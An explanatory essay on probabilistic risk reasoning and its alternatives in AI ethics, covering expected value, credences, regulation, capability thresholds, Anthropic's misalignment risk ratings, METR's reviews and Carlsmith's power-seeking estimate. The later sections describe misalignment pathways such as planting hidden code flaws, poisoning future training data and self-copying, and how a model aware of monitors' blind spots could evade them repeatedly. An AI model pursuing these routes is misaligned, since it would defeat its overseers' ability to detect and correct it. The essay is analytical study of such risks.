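# Probability and its alternatives in the ethics of AI

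## What probabilistic risk reasoning is

Probabilistic risk reasoning judges an action by the probability and severity of the harms it may cause. It is common in arguments about the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). For example, a researcher estimates the chance that an advanced system will escape human control, or a regulator estimates how often a hiring program will turn away qualified applicants, and each considers that estimate together with the severity of the harm. Some of this work concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Critics object that nobody can justify many of the numbers, and that the method leaves out harms nobody can count. Both sides use terms much older than AI, several of which have more than one meaning.

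### Risk and expected value

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five technical uses of the word. "Risk" can mean an unwanted event (lung cancer is a risk for smokers), the cause of such an event (smoking is a health risk), the event's probability, its probability multiplied by its severity, or the condition of deciding with known probabilities. Safety engineers mean probability combined with severity, and the ethical argument about AI mostly concerns risk in that sense. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from an international guide that underlies many product-safety standards. It also draws on a 1981 analysis by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, which adds a third element, a scenario describing what happens.

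The scenario matters because a probability has to attach to something definite. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, complains that talk of extinction often doesn't specify a definite hazard. Benthall breaks risk into the probability of a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable the exposed thing is, and argues that "AI" is too vague to serve as the hazard. If the fear is that AI helps someone build a deadly virus, the direct hazard is the virus, and AI affects the risk by making the virus cheaper or more likely.

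Combining probability with severity need not mean multiplying them. The British government's National Risk Register plots categories of likelihood on one axis and categories of impact on the other, and a reader can look at both. Multiplying them gives an expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to install a diagnostic program for a year. With probability 0.9, the program works and saves 10 lives. With probability 0.1, it has a hidden fault and causes 40 deaths. Counting each life as 1, the expected value of installing it is (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × −40) = 9 − 4 = 5. Doing nothing has an expected value of 0, so installing the program is better by an expected five lives. If the probability of a fault were 0.2, the expected value would be 8 − 8 = 0, and above 0.2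 the hospital would do better without the program. The decision therefore depends heavily on how the 0.1 was estimated.

### Frequencies and credences

A probability of 0.1 might come from counting. If 100 of 1,000 comparable programs had hidden faults, then 0.1 is a frequency, and the 1,000 programs are its reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new event is. Car insurers work this way. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) suggest that an insurer's estimate might shift by about 20% depending on the records used, which is accurate enough for insurance.

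It is hard to get probabilities for single events by counting. A coin tossed only once has a heads frequency of either 0 or 1, whether it is fair or bent, and a particular presidential election happens only once. There is also no single correct class to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of a philosophy professor who wants to know the probability of living to 80. The professor is male, a non-smoker and a member of many other groups, most of which have different survival rates.

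The 0.1 might instead be a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, which need not rest on any observed frequency. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti explained credences through betting. Your credence in an event is p if you would either buy or sell, at price p, a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in a hidden fault would buy or sell a bet that pays one dollar if the fault exists for ten cents. This explanation assumes that everyone has exactly one such price for every event, which may be false. Frank Ramsey developed the idea in the 1920s, and his followers add that a rational person's credences obey the laws of probability, so that the credence in a fault and the credence in no fault sum to 1. This condition is weak, because two people can satisfy it and still disagree wildly about the fault.

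An AI researcher's p(doom) is a credence, meaning how strongly they believe that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Definitions, deadlines and published figures all vary. The figures cannot be calculated from how often AI has caused extinctions in the past, because there is no record of any.

### Uncertainty and ignorance

The economist Frank Knight introduced the standard names for measured and unmeasured probabilities, "risk" and "uncertainty". *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight 1921) reserves "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes in a group of instances is known, either by calculation or from past statistics, and uses "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to belong to any such group. In practice, the difference is that risks can be pooled. An insurer with thousands of policies can group its losses until the total is largely predictable, but the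 founder of a new kind of business has no similar cases to group with.

Knight gives only partial support to the later writers who often cite him against putting probabilities on unprecedented events. He observed that people facing a unique decision still express their opinion as odds, and feel about those odds as they would about any others. He held that in a single isolated case, whether the uncertainty can be measured makes no difference to how people act. Critics of p(doom) can therefore cite Knight to argue that nobody has measured the probability, while defenders can cite him to argue that people have to act on some estimate anyway.

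Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty is also less sharp in practice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on risk points out, exact probabilities are known only for textbook devices such as dice and coins, so almost every real decision happens under uncertainty. Treating the probabilities as known is a simplification that does little harm for a machine part with a long service record, but more for a new type of part whose failure rate is an expert's guess.

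Decision makers may be ignorant of some possible outcomes, as well as uncertain how likely the known ones are. Knight allowed for occurrences so "revolutionary and unexpected" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgment. *Back to WHAT?*, a paper on research ethics in the Covid-19 pandemic, distinguishes uncertainty, where the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not, from ignorance, where only some of the outcomes are known. (Some decision theorists also use "ignorance" for merely lacking probabilities.) The hospital is uncertain if it can describe the hidden fault but cannot say how likely it is. It is ignorant if, for example, the program slowly changes how young doctors learn to read scans and nobody on the board has thought of that. Even a good estimate of the fault's probability would not account for this change. Engineers who build a bridge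 to carry two or three times the predicted load are partly guarding against causes of failure that nobody has thought of.

The term deep uncertainty covers situations in which nobody can justify a single probability and those in which nobody can justify a full list of outcomes. The people involved may also dispute what the outcomes mean, a problem that *Rethinking Disease Preparedness* calls ambiguity. Better data on likelihoods will not settle such disputes.

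### Three claims that often travel together

Arguments from risk tend to combine the claims that people can assign probabilities to uncertain harms, that the right act is the one with the highest expected value, and that ethics is mainly about preventing bad outcomes. A person can accept the first claim and reject the other two.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) divides expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, into a function that assigns values to outcomes, a function that assigns probabilities to events, and a rule for combining the two. Changing the rule does not change the probabilities, so a person can use probabilities without maximising expected value. For example, one option might carry a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies, and a second a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected deaths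 are 0.001 and 0.0005, so anyone who values all deaths equally and maximises expected value must prefer the second option. Someone who particularly dreads large disasters may prefer the first without disputing either probability.

Fairness can also lead people to accept the probabilities but reject maximising expected value. Exposing one person to a 0.9 chance of death gives fewer expected deaths (0.9) than exposing each of a hundred people to a 0.01 chance (1.0). A maximiser must therefore choose the first option, but many people who understand the arithmetic would refuse to put one person in such danger. They can still use probabilities after rejecting maximising, but maximising expected value requires probabilities, so any objection to the probabilities threatens it too.

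Ethics may not be mainly about preventing bad outcomes. Throwing a brick at someone from a high building differs morally from throwing one without checking whether anybody is below, and that difference is hard to express in a probability calculation because much of it lies in what the thrower intends. In the hospital example, a board member might accept the probability of 0.1 and the forty deaths, agree that installing the program saves five lives on average, and still vote against it because the patients who would die never agreed to the gamble. A colleague might accept the same probabilities but think the vote should depend on what the program does to the trust between doctors and patients, whether or not anyone dies.

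Reasoning with expected value is also separate from giving priority to preventing catastrophe. Expected value counts benefits along with harms, so someone who maximises it may care as much about cures as about accidents, and may even count a violated right among the harms. Someone else may hold that preventing catastrophe comes before everything and refuse to quantify it.

The claims often appear together, perhaps because risk thinking has a "deep affinity" with consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge acts by their results. The phrase is William Boyd's, quoted by the legal scholar Margot Kaminski (2023) in *Regulating the Risks of AI*. Affinity is the right word, because the one does not entail the other. Even a utilitarian, who judges acts by the welfare they produce, can decline to maximise expected utility. Some utilitarians judge an act by its actual results, which oddly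 implies that leaving a bridge unreinforced at a 50% risk of collapse was right if the bridge happened to hold.

People can also use probabilities without making grand forecasts. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that ethicists should ask which features of a plausible AI system would make particular good or bad outcomes more likely, given the institutions around it, rather than try to predict how the whole future will go. This is comparative probabilistic reasoning, and it may need no figures.

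### Forecasts about AI and predictions by AI

Critics of probability in AI ethics object to two different things. One is reasoning about AI with probabilities, as when a forecaster estimates the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. The other is the predictions that AI systems make about people, such as a bank's credit score, a welfare agency's fraud score, or the output of COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, use the term predictive optimization for decision-making that relies on machine learning to make such predictions about an individual's future. They want people to presume any such system illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids a set of recurring flaws.

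Narayanan and Kapoor contribute to both attacks, but with different arguments. Their case against extinction forecasts is largely that there are no similar past events to count. That objection is weak against a reoffending score, because courts have processed a great many defendants and someone can check later who was arrested again. The score instead has the professor's problem, because each defendant belongs to many groups with different rates and the program's designers choose which groups matter. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), Narayanan also argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a loose connection to what happens to people, so we have to look at the organisation using it. Even when a fraud score is perfectly calibrated, the agency using it can stop people's payments before investigating.

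Both kinds of reasoning are involved when a regulator estimates how likely a credit-scoring system is to wrong its applicants. The regulator is making a forecast about an AI system that itself makes predictions about people. Someone can reject the system's predictions without having to reject the regulator's estimate.

### How the vocabulary reached AI

The modern idea of risk developed alongside insurance in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Kaminski, following Boyd, traces two lasting habits of thought to this history. The first is analyzing risk across populations, which tends to average away differences between individuals. The second is thinking of a risk as something people take in return for some benefit, whereas a danger is something to avoid.

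Engineers turned the idea into a method called probabilistic risk assessment, which systematically estimates how likely a complex system is to fail and how bad the failure would be. The method came to prominence in the Apollo space programme, according to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025). The landmark Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the probability of catastrophic accidents at nuclear power plants. It also introduced "risk" into risk analysis as a word for probability times severity. The study used two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts from the disaster, such as damage to the reactor core, and works back through the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. An event tree starts from an initial mishap, such as a loss of coolant, and branches forward at each point where a safety system either works or fails. Analysts then assign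 a probability to each branch and multiply the probabilities along the path.

Multiplying the probabilities of individual failures gives the probability that they all happen together only if the failures are independent. Under that assumption, three safety valves that each fail one time in a thousand will all fail together one time in a billion. But if the valves stand in the same factory hall, one fire can destroy all three, so their failures are not independent.

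From the 1960s to the 1980s, heavily quantitative risk assessment also entered American administrative law, often combined with cost-benefit analysis, which weighs a technology's expected harms against its gains. In Boyd's account, this quantitative approach displaced an older, more precautionary style of safety regulation, in which regulators worried more about the limits of their knowledge.

AI inherited all this, along with a separate literature on existential risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how philosophers and technical researchers argued that sufficiently capable systems could do irreversible harm on a very large scale, and urged attention to improbable outcomes with enormous consequences. Although p(doom) figures attract publicity, most of that literature is qualitative, with increasingly detailed scenarios but few methods for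 assigning them probabilities. Touzet and colleagues find roughly the opposite problem with the estimates that AI developers publish, which mostly measure what a model can do. A capability is a source of risk, but how likely it is to hurt anyone depends on who uses it, against whom and how.

Several groups are now trying to apply engineers' probability calculations to these scenarios, but the methods fit poorly. Classical risk assessment depends on listing the ways a system can fail before it fails. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, point out that general-purpose AI works in open-ended settings, that its decision logic is opaque, and that its errors can be hard to spot in its output. In the terms above, methods built for risk are being applied to uncertainty and a fair amount of ignorance. Because of this, the adaptation by Wisakanto and colleagues has assessors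 place each danger in a broad band of risk and write down their assumptions, instead of calculating a failure probability from past data as a nuclear engineer would.

### The alternatives

The rivals to probabilistic risk reasoning reject different parts of it. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require protection against serious harm before anyone has established its probability. Decision theorists who work on deep uncertainty replace the single probability with a range, or compare options by their worst outcomes. Theorists of rights and consent consider who imposes a risk on whom, whether those exposed have agreed to it, and who benefits. Philosophers who believe in incommensurable values deny that lives, dignity and money can be measured on a common scale, which an expected value requires. Philosophers of technology study how machines alter people's habits,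 skills and relationships, even when the machines work as intended. Critical theory is a branch of social philosophy that examines how ideas and technologies sustain power, with the aim of changing it. Critical theorists look for structural harm, which lies in altered institutions, relations or power rather than in a single event to which a forecaster could assign a probability.

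## How far probability dominates AI ethics

Critics of probabilistic risk reasoning often say that it dominates the ethics of AI. Whether it does depends on what counts as using probability. A law can define risk in terms of probability without requiring anyone to calculate it. A company can write a formula for expected harm and fill it in with words such as "low". Some researchers do fill in numbers, and much work on AI ethics involves neither numbers nor talk of risk.

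### Official definitions

Official definitions of risk support the critics. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), combines an event's probability with the size of its consequences. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, used much the same definition in its first edition (2025).

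Most of the documents that define risk this way do not estimate it. NIST warns that poorly understood risks are hard to measure, and that failing to measure a risk does not show that it is high or low. Bengio and colleagues reported that experts disagree about how likely humans are to lose control of AI, and gave no figure of their own.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models (2025) requires more. Developers of the most capable models can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, and signatories agree to estimate the probability and severity of each large-scale risk. They may express the estimate as a word such as "moderate", as a position on a grid of likelihood and impact, or as ranges for the probability in percent and the damage in euros. To decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must define tiers based on what a model can do, but including risk estimates in those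 tiers is optional.

### Risk categories in the AI Act

The AI Act is risk-based regulation, which sets duties according to the assessed risk of a technology or use. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, explains in *Risk levels* that stricter rules apply to riskier systems, and that most applications, such as spam filters, face few rules or none. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha describes the Act as essentially product safety law that sorts systems into categories. It bans some uses, including certain kinds of manipulation, and classes others as "high-risk" because they appear on a list.

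Recruitment software, for example, is high-risk because legislators put it on that list. The category applies without proof that the software harms a given share of applicants. Some providers can escape it by arguing that their system poses no "significant risk", but the Act does not specify the probability at which a risk becomes significant. The European Parliament's draft, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, defined the term by severity, intensity, probability and duration, among other things, but the final Act has no such definition. For general-purpose models, legislators chose an easily checked figure instead of a probability. They presume that a model belongs in the most demanding class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

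Legislators may well have considered likelihood when they drew up the Act's categories, just as officials may look at crash statistics when they set a speed limit. A police officer who stops a speeding driver does not estimate the chance of a crash, and applying the Act's categories similarly takes little arithmetic. Legal critics of risk regulation, such as Kaminski, can still direct their criticism at the Act because likelihood may have shaped the categories themselves.

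### Models that calculate expected harm

A small but growing group of researchers calculates the risks of AI numerically. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks in which attackers use AI. They divided each attack into steps and modeled how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does. Human experts, and language models acting as experts, estimated how an AI with a given score on a hacking test would change each quantity. The researchers then ran simulations that drew values from the estimated ranges, which gave a spread of possible losses as well as an average.

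An example with invented figures shows the basic calculation. Suppose that without AI, 100 attackers each make 5 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected annual loss is 100 × 5 × 0.02 × $1 million = $10 million. If AI raises these figures to 120 attackers, 6 attempts each and a 3% success rate, the expected loss is $21.6 million, so AI adds $11.6 million a year. Modest increases in three factors together more than double the total.

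This is fully probabilistic risk reasoning. It works best for cyberattacks because they are frequent, have recognisable steps and cause damage that people can express in money. Even for these attacks, the probabilities are largely experts' credences about how AI will change them.

### Principles and measurements

Earlier work on AI ethics was quite different. *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) collected 84 documents from governments, companies and other bodies, most of them published after 2016, and sorted their contents under eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84, and documents that shared a principle often differed about what it required. The principles that AI should be transparent and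 avoid harm don't give a developer a method for weighing a small chance of great harm against a large chance of minor harm.

Researchers later tried to turn these principles into measurements. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) found 791 such measures in 257 computing papers. About 46% concerned fairness, 21% transparency, 14% privacy and 11% trust, while the other seven principles, including dignity and solidarity, together accounted for about 10%. Most measures applied to a model or its output rather than to the whole system in use, and many came with little guidance on what score should lead a developer to make changes.

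Many of these measures use probability for purposes other than calculating expected harm. Demographic parity, a common fairness measure, compares how often a program makes favourable decisions about members of different groups. If a lending program approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another, the gap is 15 percentage points. Those percentages are frequencies. To calculate expected harm, a researcher would also need to know how bad a refusal is for the person refused, which demographic parity does not measure.

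Differential privacy is a similar example from privacy research. This mathematical standard limits how much any one person's data can affect what a system reveals. In its basic form, adding or removing one person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, where ε is a number called the privacy budget. If ε is 0.1, the limit is about 1.105, a relative increase of about 10.5%. The limit is the same whether the record contains a shoe size or an HIV diagnosis, because the definition doesn't account for how harmful a disclosure would be.

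Some fairness researchers calculate expected value. In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) treated pretrial detention as a trade-off between preventing crime and the cost of jailing people, and calculated how much various fairness rules would reduce safety. Such work appears to be unusual, although nobody seems to have counted it. Rismani and colleagues searched for papers that measure ethical principles, so their sample cannot show how common expected-value reasoning is across AI ethics.

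### Capability thresholds

AI developers' safety frameworks often use the word "risk", but their rules mostly depend on what a model can do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI puts a model in its "High" category for biology if the model could meaningfully help novices make a known biological or chemical threat. The framework then requires stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels" in much the same way. An evaluator can test whether a model helps novices without estimating how many novices want to make a weapon.

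Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a threshold for the automation of AI research. *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that the company thinks self-improving AI may start to become a problem when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI began to accelerate it. In August 2026 Anthropic judged that it had not reached this point, though with less confidence than before. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) attributes the lower confidence partly to the company's models having become too capable for its best tests.

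A model can cross a warning threshold without posing a high risk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic's private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

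A threshold also matters only if crossing it has consequences. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary flexibility.

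### How Anthropic reached a rating of "low"

Anthropic's assessment of misalignment comes much closer to an expected-value calculation. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic considers whether a model with powerful access inside an organisation might tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions and so make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic rates this risk "low". *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had called a similar risk "very low, but not fully negligible", and the company still said "very low" in February 2026.

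*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains how the August rating works. Anthropic starts by defining a quantity, the total catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned behaviour by its most capable models. It then divides this quantity into three parts:

- harm through eight pathways that it has identified, such as planting hidden flaws in code, corrupting the training data of future models, or a model copying itself to outside computers
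- harm through any pathway that it has not identified
- harm from misalignment that someone engineers deliberately

Anthropic considers the unidentified pathways a low risk essentially because its staff tried hard to think of others. It considers deliberate engineering a low risk because a saboteur would struggle to avoid detection and probably lacks a motive.

The identified pathways get the most detailed treatment. Anthropic separates misalignment it has already observed from severe misalignment it may have missed, and divides the latter into a pervasive kind, which would show up across a wide range of situations, and a kind that appears only in particular contexts. For each, it multiplies three factors, which are roughly these:

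expected harm = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would cause if unchecked × chance that nobody stops it in time

Anthropic grades the factors in words. It says observed misalignment clearly exists, but judges that the behaviour seen so far is not catastrophic and that staff would probably stop any serious harm. It considers pervasive hidden misalignment "very unlikely" to exist, but only "somewhat likely" to be stopped from causing harm if it did, so almost all the reassurance comes from the low chance that it exists. For misalignment that appears only in some contexts, part of Anthropic's argument is that current models are not capable enough to complete every step a catastrophe would require.

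Nobody can multiply "very unlikely" by "somewhat likely to be mitigated" without assigning numbers to the words. Suppose one reader takes them to mean a 1 in 1,000 chance that pervasive misalignment exists and a 30% chance that nobody stops it, which gives 3 in 10,000. Another reader might choose 1 in 50 and 50%, which gives 1 in 100, more than thirty times as much. Both readings are reasonable, and both readers could call the result "low". Anthropic says its evidence might still support "very low", so the line between "low" and "very low" is not sharp.

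The factors also depend on one another. Anthropic's argument relies heavily on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately undermine the methods staff use to check on them. If this claim is true, finding no severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none, but if it is false, severe misalignment is both more likely to exist and less likely to be stopped.

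The argument about monitoring has the same weakness. Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably try to do harm more than once, that many attempts would happen where monitors can see them, that monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then act. If monitors caught half of all attempts, and each attempt were independent, the chance of ten attempts all escaping notice would be about one in a thousand (0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024). But the attempts would not be independent if the model knew what the monitors missed, and it could then escape notice ten times almost as easily as once.

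Safeguards can also fail for more mundane reasons. Anthropic disclosed in the same report that some of its filters against biological weapons had been off for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates the gap from May 2025 to April 2026. The company then raised its assessment of that risk.

### METR's reviews

METR, an outside evaluator, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported the February report's "very low" rating for automated research. That rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

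In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk from misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk, and unpublished examples led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

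The disagreement matters even though both organisations gave the same rating. Developers keep making models more capable, so a rating that depends on limited capabilities may not last beyond the next model, while one that depends on monitoring could last longer if the monitoring were good. And if Anthropic would have rated the risk "low" even when it was higher, outsiders can learn little from its rating. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

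### Where the critics are right

The critics are right that people in AI regulation and safety now discuss many kinds of harm as risks, but numerical probabilities do not decide most questions in AI ethics. Such numbers come mainly from people who model misuse, take part in forecasting tournaments or offer a personal p(doom). An Anthropic researcher, for example, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, according to CBS News, while the company's risk report grades dangers in words rather than numbers.

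Legislators and the developers who set capability thresholds mostly talk about risk without calculating it. The OECD does the same in its incident monitor, where *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) labels an unreleased model a hazard because it could "plausibly" lead to harm. Even writers who use equations do not always calculate anything. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) subtract society's capacity to control AI from the capabilities of AI, but they note that neither has an agreed measure and do not estimate the probability of extinction. Most of the older guidelines use neither probabilities nor the language of risk assessment, and fairness and privacy researchers use probabilities mainly to describe how systems behave.

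An objection to unjustified numbers therefore applies directly to only a small part of the field. Replacing the numbers with words does not answer the objection, because words can be just as unjustified and are harder to check. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 3% chance and twenty of them happen, the forecaster was clearly overconfident. If a company had called the same hundred risks "low", it could say afterwards that "low" meant one in five.

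## The case for probabilities and expected value

A company that calls a risk "low" is hard to prove wrong. Defenders of probabilistic risk reasoning take this as a reason to state numbers, even rough ones. They argue that a person's credences should obey the laws of probability and that, given those credences, the right choice is the one with the highest expected value.

### Betting on inconsistent credences

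De Finetti's account of credences as betting prices leads to the Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets on which someone loses money whatever happens. Suppose a board member has a credence of 0.3 that the hospital's diagnostic program has a hidden fault and 0.8 that it has none. The board member then thinks 30 cents is a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if there is a fault, and 80 cents is fair for a bet that pays $1 if there isn't. If a bookmaker sells the board member both bets, the board member spends $1.10 and collects only $1, because exactly one bet must win. If the credences were 0.2 and 0.7, the bookmaker would instead buy both bets from the board member for 90 cents and collect $1. The board member can avoid a sure loss only if the two credences sum to 1.

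A similar trick works on anyone who breaks the multiplication rule, which sets the probability of two things both happening at the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Suppose the board member has a credence of 0.5 in a fault, 0.4 that a fault would kill a patient if there were one, and 0.3 that there is a fault and it kills a patient. The last figure should be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The bookmaker offers three trades, all at the board member's own prices:

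- The board member buys, for 30 cents, a bet that pays $1 if a fault kills a patient.
- The board member sells the same bet for 40 cents, on the condition that the buyer gets the 40 cents back if there is no fault.
- The board member sells, for 20 cents, a bet that pays 40 cents if there is a fault.

If there is no fault, the board member loses the 30 cents, refunds the 40 and keeps the 20, for a net loss of 10 cents. The net loss is also 10 cents if there is a fault, whether harmless or fatal.

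No set of bets that a person considers fair can guarantee them a loss if their credences obey the laws of probability. One objection is that people can simply refuse to bet. Defenders answer that the bets only reveal a conflict that was already there, since the board member priced a bet on a fatal fault at 30 cents directly, while the other two credences implied a price of 20 cents. A better objection is that a person might be willing to buy a bet at 20 cents and sell it at 40, but do neither at prices in between. Theories that use ranges of probabilities start from this objection.

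### From preferences to expected utility

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem that is still the main argument for maximising. It concerns lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities, and people whose preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
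- Transitivity: a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: a person who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds.

Anyone who satisfies all four axioms ranks lotteries as if they had assigned each outcome a numerical utility and preferred the lottery with the higher expected utility. The choice of zero and unit is arbitrary, as it is for temperature. Suppose a patient gives full health a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, and is indifferent between living with a chronic illness and having an operation that cures 90% of patients and kills 10%. Life with the illness then has a utility of 0.9, and the patient should refuse any operation with a lower success rate.

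The axioms are hard to give up. Someone who violates transitivity by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a cent for each swap and end up with the original option, three cents poorer. The case for independence is that if two gambles on a coin toss both give you C on tails, that outcome gives you no reason to choose one over the other. People who say that no gain could justify any risk of death seem to reject continuity, but most of them accept a small risk of death when they drive to a shop to save a few dollars. Completeness is more doubtful, and people who think some values are incommensurable deny it.

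Utility in the theorem measures a person's own preferences, which may include a special dread of disasters, so the theorem does not require anyone to maximise expected lives. Someone can satisfy every axiom and still prefer a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death to a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty deaths, if they regard fifty deaths as more than a hundred times as bad as one.

Deriving a rule for society from expected utility requires a further premise. The economist John Harsanyi supplied one in 1955, when he assumed that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. He proved that if society as a whole and every individual also satisfy the axioms, society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Critics who want to spread risks fairly usually deny that independence applies to society as a whole.

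### Choosing without stating a probability

People who refuse to put a probability on a harm still have to act. If the hospital's board cares only about saving lives and installs the program without estimating the probability of a fault, it acts as though that probability were below the break-even figure of 0.2. If the board puts off the decision, people whom a working program would have saved will die. Nick Bostrom (2026) makes the same point about delaying advanced AI in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Some 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. Bostrom thinks sufficiently advanced AI could prevent many of these deaths, so people could also die because of a delay.

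An outsider can't infer the board's credence from its decision, because the decision also depends on what the board values. A board that thought a fault fairly likely might still install the program to please a donor. Boards therefore have a reason to state their probabilities openly.

Words such as "serious" are a poor substitute for probabilities. Two board members can agree that the risk of a fault is serious when one means 2% and the other means 30%. The first should vote to install the program and the second against it, and neither will know why they disagree.

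### Carlsmith's chain of conditional probabilities

The best-known attempt to state such numbers for AI is a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. As summarised in *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, Carlsmith split the path to an existential catastrophe into steps, gave each step a probability and multiplied the probabilities together. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

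| Step, by 2070 | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands its strategic situation and outperforms people at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
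| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The steps are far from independent, but unlike the engineers with their three valves, Carlsmith can still multiply his credences, because each one is conditional on the earlier steps.

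Critics can use the table to show exactly where they disagree. Someone who accepts every other figure but doubles the third and fifth to 80% gets a total of about 21%. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, an online discussion of the report, one reader objected that a 5% chance of catastrophe means 95% confidence that there won't be one, which seemed far too high. Carlsmith had called the estimate highly unstable, and a year later raised it to more than 10%. Nate Soares, another reviewer, put the risk above 77%, though all of these people would call the danger serious.

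The method can also mislead. If an analyst splits a prediction into ten steps and gives each one an 80% chance, the combined probability is only 11%, and the analyst may not notice that this is partly due to the number of steps. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that Carlsmith's framing biases readers towards low estimates, because it asks how a catastrophe could happen instead of how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. If reaching that state takes four achievements, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance of success is 41% and the risk is 59%.

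In a reply during discussion of the draft report, Carlsmith agreed that many-stage arguments raise this problem, but he thought that leaving a claim undivided could hide how many things have to be true at once. He added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises and includes a version that argues for catastrophe as well as against it. This is a sensible use of coherence, because someone who reaches 5% by one route and 59% by the other has to change at least one of their credences, though coherence doesn't determine which.

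### From probabilities to priorities

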